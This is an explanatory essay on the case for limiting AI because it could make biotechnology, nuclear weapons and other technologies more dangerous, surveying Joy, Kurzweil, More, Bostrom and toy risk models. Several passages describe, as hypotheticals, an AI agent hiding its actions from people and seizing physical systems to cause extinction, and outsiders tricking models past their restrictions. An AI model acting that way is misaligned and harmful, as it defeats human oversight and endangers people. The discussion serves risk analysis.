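# The case for limiting AI because it could make other powerful technologies more dangerous

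## What the argument says and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) can make other powerful technologies easier to use, for good and for harm. These technologies might include gene synthesis, nuclear arsenals, quantum computers and robots. A model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen, and a program that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an intruder. Policy analysts call this property dual use. Some people therefore conclude that governments or companies should limit AI by restricting the size, speed, abilities or users of AI systems while other AI development continues. These limits are narrower than a ban, which would forbid a whole kind of AI development.

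The argument mostly concerns frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and global security, says that by May 2026 the leading models could write and debug software, analyze scientific material, generate realistic synthetic media and help plan operations with many steps, though unevenly. Developers train such a model by running an enormous calculation over text and other data, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that models get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, where they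 can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and the developer cannot recall.

### The five premises

The case for limits rests on five premises:

- P1: Some technologies could cause disaster if people misuse or mishandle them.
- P2: AI makes such a disaster more likely.
- P3: AI's help to defenders, together with safeguards on those technologies (screening DNA orders, for instance), will not cancel the increase.
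- P4: Limits on AI would reduce the danger.
- P5: The reduction is worth the benefits given up, and a ban would cost more than it adds.

Few people dispute P1 in general, but it needs to be checked separately for each technology. It is plainly true of nuclear weapons. For self-replicating nanomachines, which were prominent in the early history of the argument, it remains a guess because nobody has built one. To refute P1 for a given technology, a critic would have to show that nobody could use it to cause mass harm, either because it does not work or because existing defenses would contain it.

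P2 depends on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other means available, such as an internet search. P2 is false for an attacker who gets no further with the best model than with a search engine and textbooks. It is also false if something other than knowledge holds attackers back. Amodei accepts P2, but thinks the best objection to it is that the unstable people who would gain most from AI's help may not have the patience for a project that takes months, or may not want a weapon that could infect them too. He considers this weak protection, since it would fail if even one such person had the patience and the motive.

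P3 is a claim about a net effect, so neither a list of harmful uses nor a list of helpful ones can settle whether it is true. The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula from national security planning in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Suppose AI doubles the threat by making attackers twice as capable. If defenders use AI to halve the vulnerability, risk is unchanged and P3 is false. If they reduce the vulnerability by only a quarter, risk still rises by half.

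P4 fails if AI development moves to a company or country outside the limit. It would also fail if the dangerous ability already existed in open-weight models, or in models too small for the limit to cover.

P5 compares a limit on AI with no limit and with a ban. Let p₀ be the chance of disaster with no limit, p₁ the chance under a limit and p₂ the chance under a ban. Let D be the harm a disaster would do, and let C₁ and C₂ be the value of the benefits people lose under the limit and under the ban. A limit is worth having when (p₀ − p₁) × D is greater than C₁. A ban is not worth the further loss of benefits when (p₁ − p₂) × D is smaller than C₂ − C₁. A critic can therefore attack P5 by arguing either that even a limit sacrifices too many benefits or that a ban would reduce the expected harm by enough to justify the further loss.

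A larger D does not always strengthen the case for limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent and a ban cuts it to 1 percent. If the disaster is human extinction, D is so large that the limit is easily justified, but so is the ban. Anyone who defends limits by pointing to extinction has to explain why a ban would remove little additional risk.

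### How large a disaster

"Disaster" in these premises can mean a regional event that kills thousands, a global catastrophe that kills millions or billions but leaves survivors to rebuild, or human extinction. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people and injured hundreds, falls below this range.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to see whether AI could cause human extinction. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. As he reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), nuclear weapons did not disprove it. An AI that launched all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads would cause a cataclysm, but people live too far apart for the explosions to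 reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of its victims would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Reducing the population to 8,000 would require a pathogen that infected everyone and spared only one person in a million.

Vermeer's team found two routes to human extinction that it could not dismiss. One was a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, which an AI would have to spread quickly around the world and carry into communities that had sealed themselves off. The other was the secret manufacture of a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The team thought neither could happen by accident. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* also does not rule out extinction, though it grants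 that extinction may seem unlikely.

These results bear only on the extinction end of the scale. Nuclear war would be a catastrophe even though it would probably leave survivors, and the case for limiting AI to prevent an epidemic that kills a million people is no weaker if extinction proves close to impossible. Conversely, an experiment in which a chatbot helped novices grow a dangerous virus would support P2 for an outbreak but not for extinction, which requires near-total lethality, worldwide delivery and some way of reaching people in hiding.

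In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks, objected to RAND's analysis. It argued that isolated survivors would be safe only for a while, because once humans had lost control to an AI, the AI would have unlimited time to kill them. That is a fair answer if the attacker is a hostile AI that already rules, but a terrorist group would not have unlimited time.

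### Misuse by people and harm by AI itself

The fear that AI will pursue harmful goals of its own is probably better known to the public than the argument that it could make other technologies more dangerous, and the two are easy to confuse. Amodei separates them with a thought experiment. He imagines that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears somewhere in the world around 2027. A security adviser would want to know whether the country meant harm, a concern Amodei calls "autonomy risks". If its citizens were instead mercenaries who did whatever a customer asked, the adviser would still have to worry about terrorists hiring a few of them, which Amodei calls "misuse for destruction".

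The argument for limits in P1 to P5 depends only on the risk that people will misuse AI. Making a model perfectly obedient would solve the autonomy problem but leave the misuse problem, because the model would also obey people who want to cause harm.

The fears overlap when an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) uses the dangerous technology itself. Vermeer's team studied this case and concluded that such an agent would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and keep going after society had collapsed. Only the first of these concerns the AI's goals. Control of the physical systems depends on how well people guard laboratories, launch systems and chemical plants, so some precautions work against both terrorists and rogue agents. Vermeer recommends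 fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on heat-trapping chemicals and better surveillance for pandemics.

Whether a person or an AI agent releases the pathogen matters a great deal for P4 but not for P2, which requires only that AI made the release more likely. A rule about who may use a powerful model could stop a terrorist from using it, but wouldn't stop an agent from misbehaving inside the company that built it. The Federation of American Scientists notes a similar blurring in its own formula, where weak oversight of a very powerful AI counts as a vulnerability until people lose control, after which the AI itself is a threat.

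### Bill Joy's essay

Much of this reasoning goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*. Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as hostile to technology. He said his unease began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that humans would merge with robots. The essay deals with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics, which Joy shortened to GNR.

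Joy thought people would need fewer resources to misuse these technologies than to build the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century. For a long time, building a nuclear weapon required rare raw materials and closely held information, and biological and chemical weapons programs usually required large-scale operations. He believed GNR technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, so small groups and individuals could use them to cause mass destruction. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

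He was even more troubled by self-replication, because an engineered organism or a nanomachine could copy itself and spread, while a bomb explodes only once. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but corporations were pursuing GNR for profit, under competitive pressure and with products people wanted.

Joy had little evidence of how large the danger was. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Neither figure shows how much of the risk comes from any one technology.

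In his essay, Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and he already saw enormous power, for better or worse, in combining that computing with genetics and the physical sciences. But he treated intelligent machines mainly as a hazard in their own right, a possible successor to the human species. Later writers treated AI as something that makes the other hazards worse.

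Joy also held a bleak version of P3. He doubted defenses could be ready in time, and he thought building them would be about as dangerous as the threats. For example, Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system of nanomachines to protect the biosphere, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere instead. Joy's view goes well beyond P3, which requires only that defense fall short, and he supported it with analogies rather than measurements.

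The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. It is unclear how much he wanted to give up. He wrote of relinquishing "certain" GNR technologies but didn't list them, and he thought that rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. He was more specific about enforcement. Using the American decision to abandon biological weapons as his model, he called for inspections on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories. He also wanted scientists to take an ethical oath and be ready to blow the whistle. He admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy.

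### The replies of Kurzweil and More

Kurzweil is known as an optimist, but in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he accepted P1. He wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible, and he expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend toward miniaturization in countless separate projects, so nobody could stop it without restricting the rest of technology too. If governments banned it anyway, he thought, development would continue in secret and only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

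Kurzweil favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, which forbids particular designs. He cited a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate itself in a natural environment. He also gave the example of nanomachines that must fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server. He admitted this would not work for living organisms, which carry their own instructions.

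Kurzweil cited computer viruses as a reason for confidence in defense. People had once feared that they would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that the damage they did was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that society would respond far more intensely to something lethal. But an intense response can still be slow. Engineers can copy a software fix to millions of machines in hours. As Amodei points out, a biological agent spreads by itself, while defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across large populations.

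Max More, a philosopher and the founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits, answered Joy in May 2000 with the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. More credited Kurzweil with already making the case that relinquishment was unworkable, but his own reply is much angrier than Kurzweil's. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he argued, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, and six billion people would not all give up technologies that promised medicine, wealth and military strength. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible developers and leave the power with everyone else. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and put more work into defenses.

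More's other objection was moral. He compared Joy to Pascal, who argued that belief in God requires little sacrifice and might win an eternal reward. More wrote that relinquishment looks like a good bet only because Joy treats the losses as small, when they include everyone who would die of diseases that the technology might have cured. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, More would not necessarily choose it, because he did not regard survival as the highest value. Evidence about risk cannot settle that disagreement. Some of his forecasts have dated. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant danger next to nanotechnology and runaway AI, whereas Amodei now worries most about biology.

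Joy's forecasts have dated too. James Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, observes that Joy's nanomachines are still science fiction and that gene editing looks more promising than frightening. He also suspects that the essay did some harm. The American government's nanotechnology program, which began in 2000, never pursued the ambitious molecular manufacturing that Drexler had described, and Pethokoukis thinks fears like Joy's may be part of the reason, though he doesn't prove it. If he is right, the loss of that research should be counted as a harm under P5, but it is hard to measure because nobody knows what the research would have produced.

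Kurzweil applied his old position to AI in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, he wrote that he had not signed because he thought the letter's criterion was too vague, those who paused might fall far behind those who did not, and more tailored measures could address the signers' concerns.

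Amodei read Joy's essay when it first appeared, and he draws from it the idea that mass destruction takes both motive and ability. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, and such people seldom want to kill at random. AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive. Even so, Amodei finds Joy too pessimistic and rejects giving up whole areas of technology.

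### Convergence and the formal argument

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, has named the modern form of the worry "AI convergence." The institute's *AI Convergence* uses the term to mean that the dual-use nature of AI amplifies the dual-use nature of other technologies. The institute criticizes policymakers for usually studying each technology separately. It divides the subject into biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and nuclear weapons.

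It also distinguishes convergence "by technology" from convergence "by security environment". Its examples suggest that in the first kind, AI is combined with another technology, as when a chemist uses it to design a new toxic compound. In the second, AI makes the circumstances around an unchanged technology more dangerous, as when AI-generated disinformation pushes two nuclear powers toward war. A limit aimed at chemical design would do nothing about the disinformation. The Federation of American Scientists later held meetings with the institute about these overlaps over 18 months, and came to describe AI as a force multiplier for existing risks.

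The research group AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024) sets out the reasoning as a short formal argument ("x-risk" means existential risk). Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart start from the premise that some non-AI technologies would endanger humanity if anyone developed them. They add that AI will markedly speed up the development of harmful technologies and markedly widen access to them, and conclude that AI development poses an existential risk. They give four versions of the argument, based on faster discovery, destructive power in the hands of small groups, projects that no longer need many willing workers, and accidents.

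Grace and her coauthors give counterarguments to most of these versions. AI that supplies more mental labor in general should also speed up the work of reducing risks, which directly challenges P3. Several versions give no indication of how strong the effect is. Many technologies speed up technological progress, so it is unclear that AI is worse than the others. This last point conflicts with the Future of Life Institute's view that AI is "uniquely capable" of amplifying other risks. It matters for policy because an advocate of limits would need a reason to single out AI if it were only one accelerator among many.

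The argument from AI Impacts roughly covers P1 and P2 for the most severe disasters. It has no premise about whether a limit would work or what its drawbacks would be, so a reader could accept every step and still oppose any restriction on AI. Vermeer comes close to that position. He thinks AI could cause human extinction, but he rejects a shutdown because people care a great deal about the benefits they expect from AI.

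## How AI could make another technology more dangerous

P2 is the claim that AI makes a disaster with some other technology more likely. AI could do this in at least five ways. It could speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies, give more people access to existing ones, let a handful of people run a harmful project that once needed hundreds, cause more accidents as powerful tools spread, or push people into making decisions too fast to correct them. The first four come from AI Impacts' argument about catastrophic tools. The five are worth separating because they call for different remedies. For example, restricting who may use a model would not slow discovery inside a government weapons laboratory.

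### Faster discovery and wider access

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, uses the atomic bomb to illustrate faster discovery. The physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, five years before the discovery of fission. AI Impacts suggests that a large surge of intelligent effort might uncover several world-ending technologies in quick succession.

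In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to cause a surge in technological progress. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, they think a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. At ten times the historical speed, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, leaving very little time to build defenses or negotiate treaties.

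AI Impacts itself objects that the same surge would also speed up protective research. Another objection is that research takes more than thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, and the developers of a new weapon may have to run slow experiments too. A third objection, from the online discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. This objection matters less for smaller disasters, which existing technologies can already cause.

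AI could make a technology more dangerous by helping more people use it, even without any new discovery. For example, a novice who cannot get a published laboratory procedure to work might ask a model what went wrong. One version of AI Impacts' argument concerns technologies that would give small groups extreme destructive power without giving other people a matching defense.

The usual reply is that attackers may lack something other than knowledge, such as materials. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would take only plutonium powder, high explosive and a few things from a hardware store (recounted in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*). Advice from a chatbot would not help an attacker much in obtaining the plutonium.

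*Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, says terrorists and rogue states are less likely to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and powerful governments will probably control it. But outsiders might trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, steal it, or use an open-weight model. The profile also cites a 2023 survey in which 73 percent of the AI researchers who answered the question had "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would let dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. The surveyors could not tell whether respondents thought this was likely or only that it would be terrible, so the figure is poor evidence of how much AI widens access to such tools.

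### Fewer helpers, more accidents, less time

Large projects have so far needed many workers, which makes it hard to carry out a project that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. AI Impacts argues that AI will remove this obstacle by replacing most of the workers. If a secret weapons program had 500 staff, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of it staying secret would be 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 percent. With ten staff and AI doing the rest of the work, the chance would be about 90 percent.

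Those numbers are invented, and exposure doesn't always stop a project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, helped the Soviet Union, but the project still succeeded. Many of its scientists had justified their work by the danger of Nazi Germany getting the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. Reluctant staff may therefore do little to stop a government. They are probably a bigger obstacle for a cult, which has fewer people to draw on, so AI would make more difference to a cult. It would still need people to handle materials and equipment, since software cannot do that alone.

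Powerful technologies can cause harm by accident. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more energy, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. AI Impacts reasons that AI will speed up the discovery of powerful technologies and that accidents become more likely as these technologies spread.

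An obvious counterargument, which AI Impacts does not list, is that AI could also improve safety by checking calculations and watching equipment for faults. But if ten times as many laboratories worked with dangerous organisms, the accident rate per laboratory would have to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the total number of accidents the same. Nobody knows whether AI would improve safety faster than it increased the number of users.

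MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at ten times its real speed, lasting 31 hours, to show what rushed decisions might do. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum, and the Soviet submarine officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." People in the imagined crisis have less time to notice a mistake, though the weapons are no more powerful than the real ones.

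People can sometimes choose to act more slowly than their machines allow, and AI advisers might help them understand a crisis sooner. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could improve the detection of nuclear launches and prevent false alarms like the one that nearly caused a war in 1983. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human decisions would struggle to keep up with rapid progress, but they do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

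Each of the five mechanisms gives a reason to think that AI raises risk, but none shows that the increase is more than tiny. AI Impacts' summary says that AI will "markedly" speed up and spread harmful technologies, but gives no evidence for an effect of that size. Suppose the chance of a disaster this decade is 1 percent without AI and 1.01 percent with it. P2 is then true, but even a perfect limit on AI would remove only 0.01 percentage points of risk, which might not justify the lost benefits under P5.

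### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper is the best-known attempt to think about dangerous inventions in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), while others have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

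Nuclear weapons were what Bostrom calls a gray ball, a technology that does harm but doesn't destroy civilization, because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would have speculated about the reason until some of them worked it out. Bostrom thinks many cities would eventually have been destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

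Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." Devastation here is far short of extinction. It means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, now more than a billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, "the apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves.

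Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, have a strong incentive to use a devastating weapon, for instance because whoever strikes first will survive.
- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating.
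- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident, as if a physics experiment unexpectedly converted the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Whether something counts as a Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy and how destructive each attack is. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. That might not devastate civilization, since most cities would probably escape. But if the same team could produce a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. So the same amount of help from AI could be tolerable with one technology and catastrophic with another, which is a good reason to test P1 and P2 separately in each case.

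### What Bostrom concludes and what critics answer

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He rejects a general halt to technology because he thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favors giving up particularly dangerous work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He also favors differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can gain time, but he doubts it would be enough if destruction remained much easier than protection.

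He also doesn't expect much from reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual." He estimates that halving this group might cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or in any other tenfold range. If 1,000 people have the motive, they can cover three of these ranges. Halving the group to 500 removes about 0.3 of a range, or a tenth of the risk. If a million people have the motive, they can cover six ranges, and halving the group removes only a twentieth of the risk.

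Bostrom thinks general protection would require far more effective preventive policing and global governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world economic output. Global governance would also be necessary because states might refuse to police their citizens or might themselves have reasons to attack. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could entrench a despotic regime, and he does not say whether the protection would be worth that danger.

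Much of the criticism concerns this remedy. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, present the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically embracing security thinking may lead. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes for the sake of argument that the urn contains a black ball, but still denies that universal state surveillance would help. Both objections could be right even if the hypothesis is true, because a vulnerable world may have no acceptable remedy.

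In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. He argues that invention is not a random draw, because every technology grows out of related ones, and that researchers could map these connections to find dangerous technologies in advance. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection when he suggests that the balls might have textures that give clues to their color. But nobody has made a nearly complete map, and Ćirković's argument for trying relies largely on past examples of people wrongly predicting that something was impossible.

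Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. He thinks totalitarianism radicalizes many of the people in it, so a surveillance state might create some of the people it was meant to catch. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional character isn't evidence of how common such people are, but his general point is plausible and seems to weaken the case for Bostrom's remedy.

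Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, contrasts Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He sees the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. He says he believed in the friendly world for most of his life but now takes the vulnerable one seriously.

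One argument for the friendly world is that any easy way to cause a catastrophe would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that chance events cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, whereas people who understand a subject know where to look. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium dust. Its inhabitants might never have seen fire and would find the idea absurd. But once they had learned enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that burned everything in its path. If AI speeds up understanding, long periods without a disaster are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

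The case for limiting AI does not depend on the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom claims that devastation becomes extremely likely, whereas P2 requires only that AI raise the chance of a disaster, and that disaster could be far smaller than the devastation Bostrom describes.

### A model of the attack rate

A simple model makes the question of size easier to think about. It covers deliberate attacks by individuals and ignores wars and accidents:

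Attacks per year = people with intent × share who are capable × chance of success

Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to carry out a mass-casualty attack, 0.1 percent of them are capable of a serious attempt, and each capable person makes one attempt a year with a 5 percent chance of success. The rate is then 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years on average. If successful attacks occur independently at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt), or about 39 percent over ten years.

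If AI made ten times as many of these people capable of an attack, the rate would rise to 0.5 a year, and the chance of at least one attack within ten years to about 99 percent.

All the inputs are invented, so neither percentage is a forecast. Because the model multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the rate. The share of capable people matters most here because it has the most room to grow and AI is most likely to change it. It could in principle rise a thousandfold, from 0.1 percent to 100 percent, while the chance of success could rise only twentyfold. Researchers who measure uplift in biology are trying to find out how much AI changes these two inputs.

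A tenfold increase in capable people need not mean a tenfold increase in attacks, because the newcomers may be less skilled than the person who was already capable without AI. If that person has a 5 percent chance of success each year and nine newcomers each have a 1 percent chance, the rate is 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14 successful attacks a year, and the chance of at least one in ten years is about 75 percent.

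It would also be a mistake to estimate the capable share from the general population, because capable people may not be the ones with intent. Amodei observes that trained biologists usually have careers and a lot to lose, which suggests that skill is rarer among would-be mass murderers than among other people. If the share is 0.01 percent, the rate without AI is only 0.005 a year, and the ten-year chance is about 5 percent. But if AI then raised the share to 1 percent, the rate would grow a hundredfold, because AI would have given skill to people who had the motive but lacked the training.

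The number of people who intend to cause mass destruction is just as uncertain. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the number is not zero. But many who say they want mass destruction may never attempt it, and some may want political concessions they could pursue in other ways. The number may also rise after an attack, since Bostrom expects a first success to give other people the idea. Attacks would then come in clusters rather than at the steady rate the model assumes.

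We can't determine the inputs from a lack of past attacks either. At the original rate of 0.05 attacks a year, there is a 22 percent chance of no attacks in 30 years, so 30 years without one would be only weak evidence that the rate was much lower.

### When defense gains more than attack

The model so far includes only attackers' use of AI. Defenders can also use it to design vaccines, detect outbreaks and repair software, which would lower the chance that an attack succeeds. To offset a tenfold rise in the number of capable attackers, they would have to cut that chance from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The first half of P3 is that AI will not help defenders this much.

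Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defense the offense-defense balance. *Offense-defense balance* (2025) quotes a definition that compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend three dollars to overcome one dollar of defense, the balance favors defense. According to the theory, arms races become more intense and war more likely as the advantage of attack grows. Theorists also consider whether attack and defense require different forces. AI can often serve both, since attackers and defenders can use the same model to find software flaws. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives examples of how AI can help both sides and proposes a classification of the factors that shift the balance.

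Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It uses contest success functions, formulas that turn the two sides' investments into a chance of winning. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, growing investment favored attackers when investment was low and defenders when it was high. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks explains that this happens with software because better tools at first help attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but eventually defenders find every flaw.

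Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that he finds and the defender misses, so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × p × (1 − p). When p is 10 percent, that number is 9. If AI raises p to 50 percent for both sides, it rises to 25. It falls back to 9 at 90 percent and to zero at 100 percent. This assumes that the defender has tools as good as the attacker's and immediately repairs every flaw he finds, and that new versions of the program add no new flaws.

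Those assumptions are more realistic for software, where engineers can quickly copy a fix, than for medicine, where a vaccine must first go through trials, approval and manufacture. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic. The American drug regulator held a key meeting on it almost a month after its final trial results were announced, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' public notice. That notice period would be no shorter if AI designed the next vaccine in a day.

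The risk also grows with the number of targets. Suppose defenders must protect 100 sites and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious weakness. The chance that at least one site is open to attack is then 63 percent. Cutting the chance at each site to 0.1 percent lowers the overall chance to about 10 percent, but defenders would have to make that improvement at every site, because an attacker needs to find only one weak site.

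Defenders can have an advantage when an attack requires many steps. If each of ten steps has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, the attacker has only a 35 percent chance of completing all ten unnoticed. Defenders also do better when they can closely watch a few points that everyone has to pass through. For example, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that customers would not own synthesis machines. AI could help these companies recognize dangerous orders.

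History gives some reason for optimism. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* cites Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that attackers and defenders have both become much more capable in computing and biology over the past century without a large shift in the balance between them. Attacks have not become more common relative to the use of the technology, and he thinks AI may follow the same pattern. But if use grows while the rate of attacks stays constant, the number of attacks still rises. That may be tolerable for computer fraud, where society can absorb many small losses, but not for engineered pandemics, where one successful attack could kill millions.

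A single judgment about the offense-defense balance can also hide these differences. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* (2026) questions the concept and notes that people who work on biosecurity commonly call their field "offense-dominant" and hope that new technology will reverse this. It quotes Amodei, who believes that attackers have the advantage in biology but that future technology could conceivably shift it toward defense. Someone would still have to pay to install the defenses, and Nielsen points out that markets supply too little protection of this kind because much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it.

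P3 could therefore be true for a few years even if defense has the advantage in the long run. In the attack-rate model, suppose AI raises the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 attacks a year for three years, before better defenses bring it back down. The chance of at least one attack during those three years is about 78 percent, compared with 14 percent if the rate had stayed at 0.05.

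## AI and biotechnology

Biotechnology is the example people most often give for P2. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. That figure measures opinion, and it combines experts who think the risk has already grown with those who only expect it to. Biology, unlike most fields, also has experiments that measure uplift directly.

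### From an idea to an outbreak

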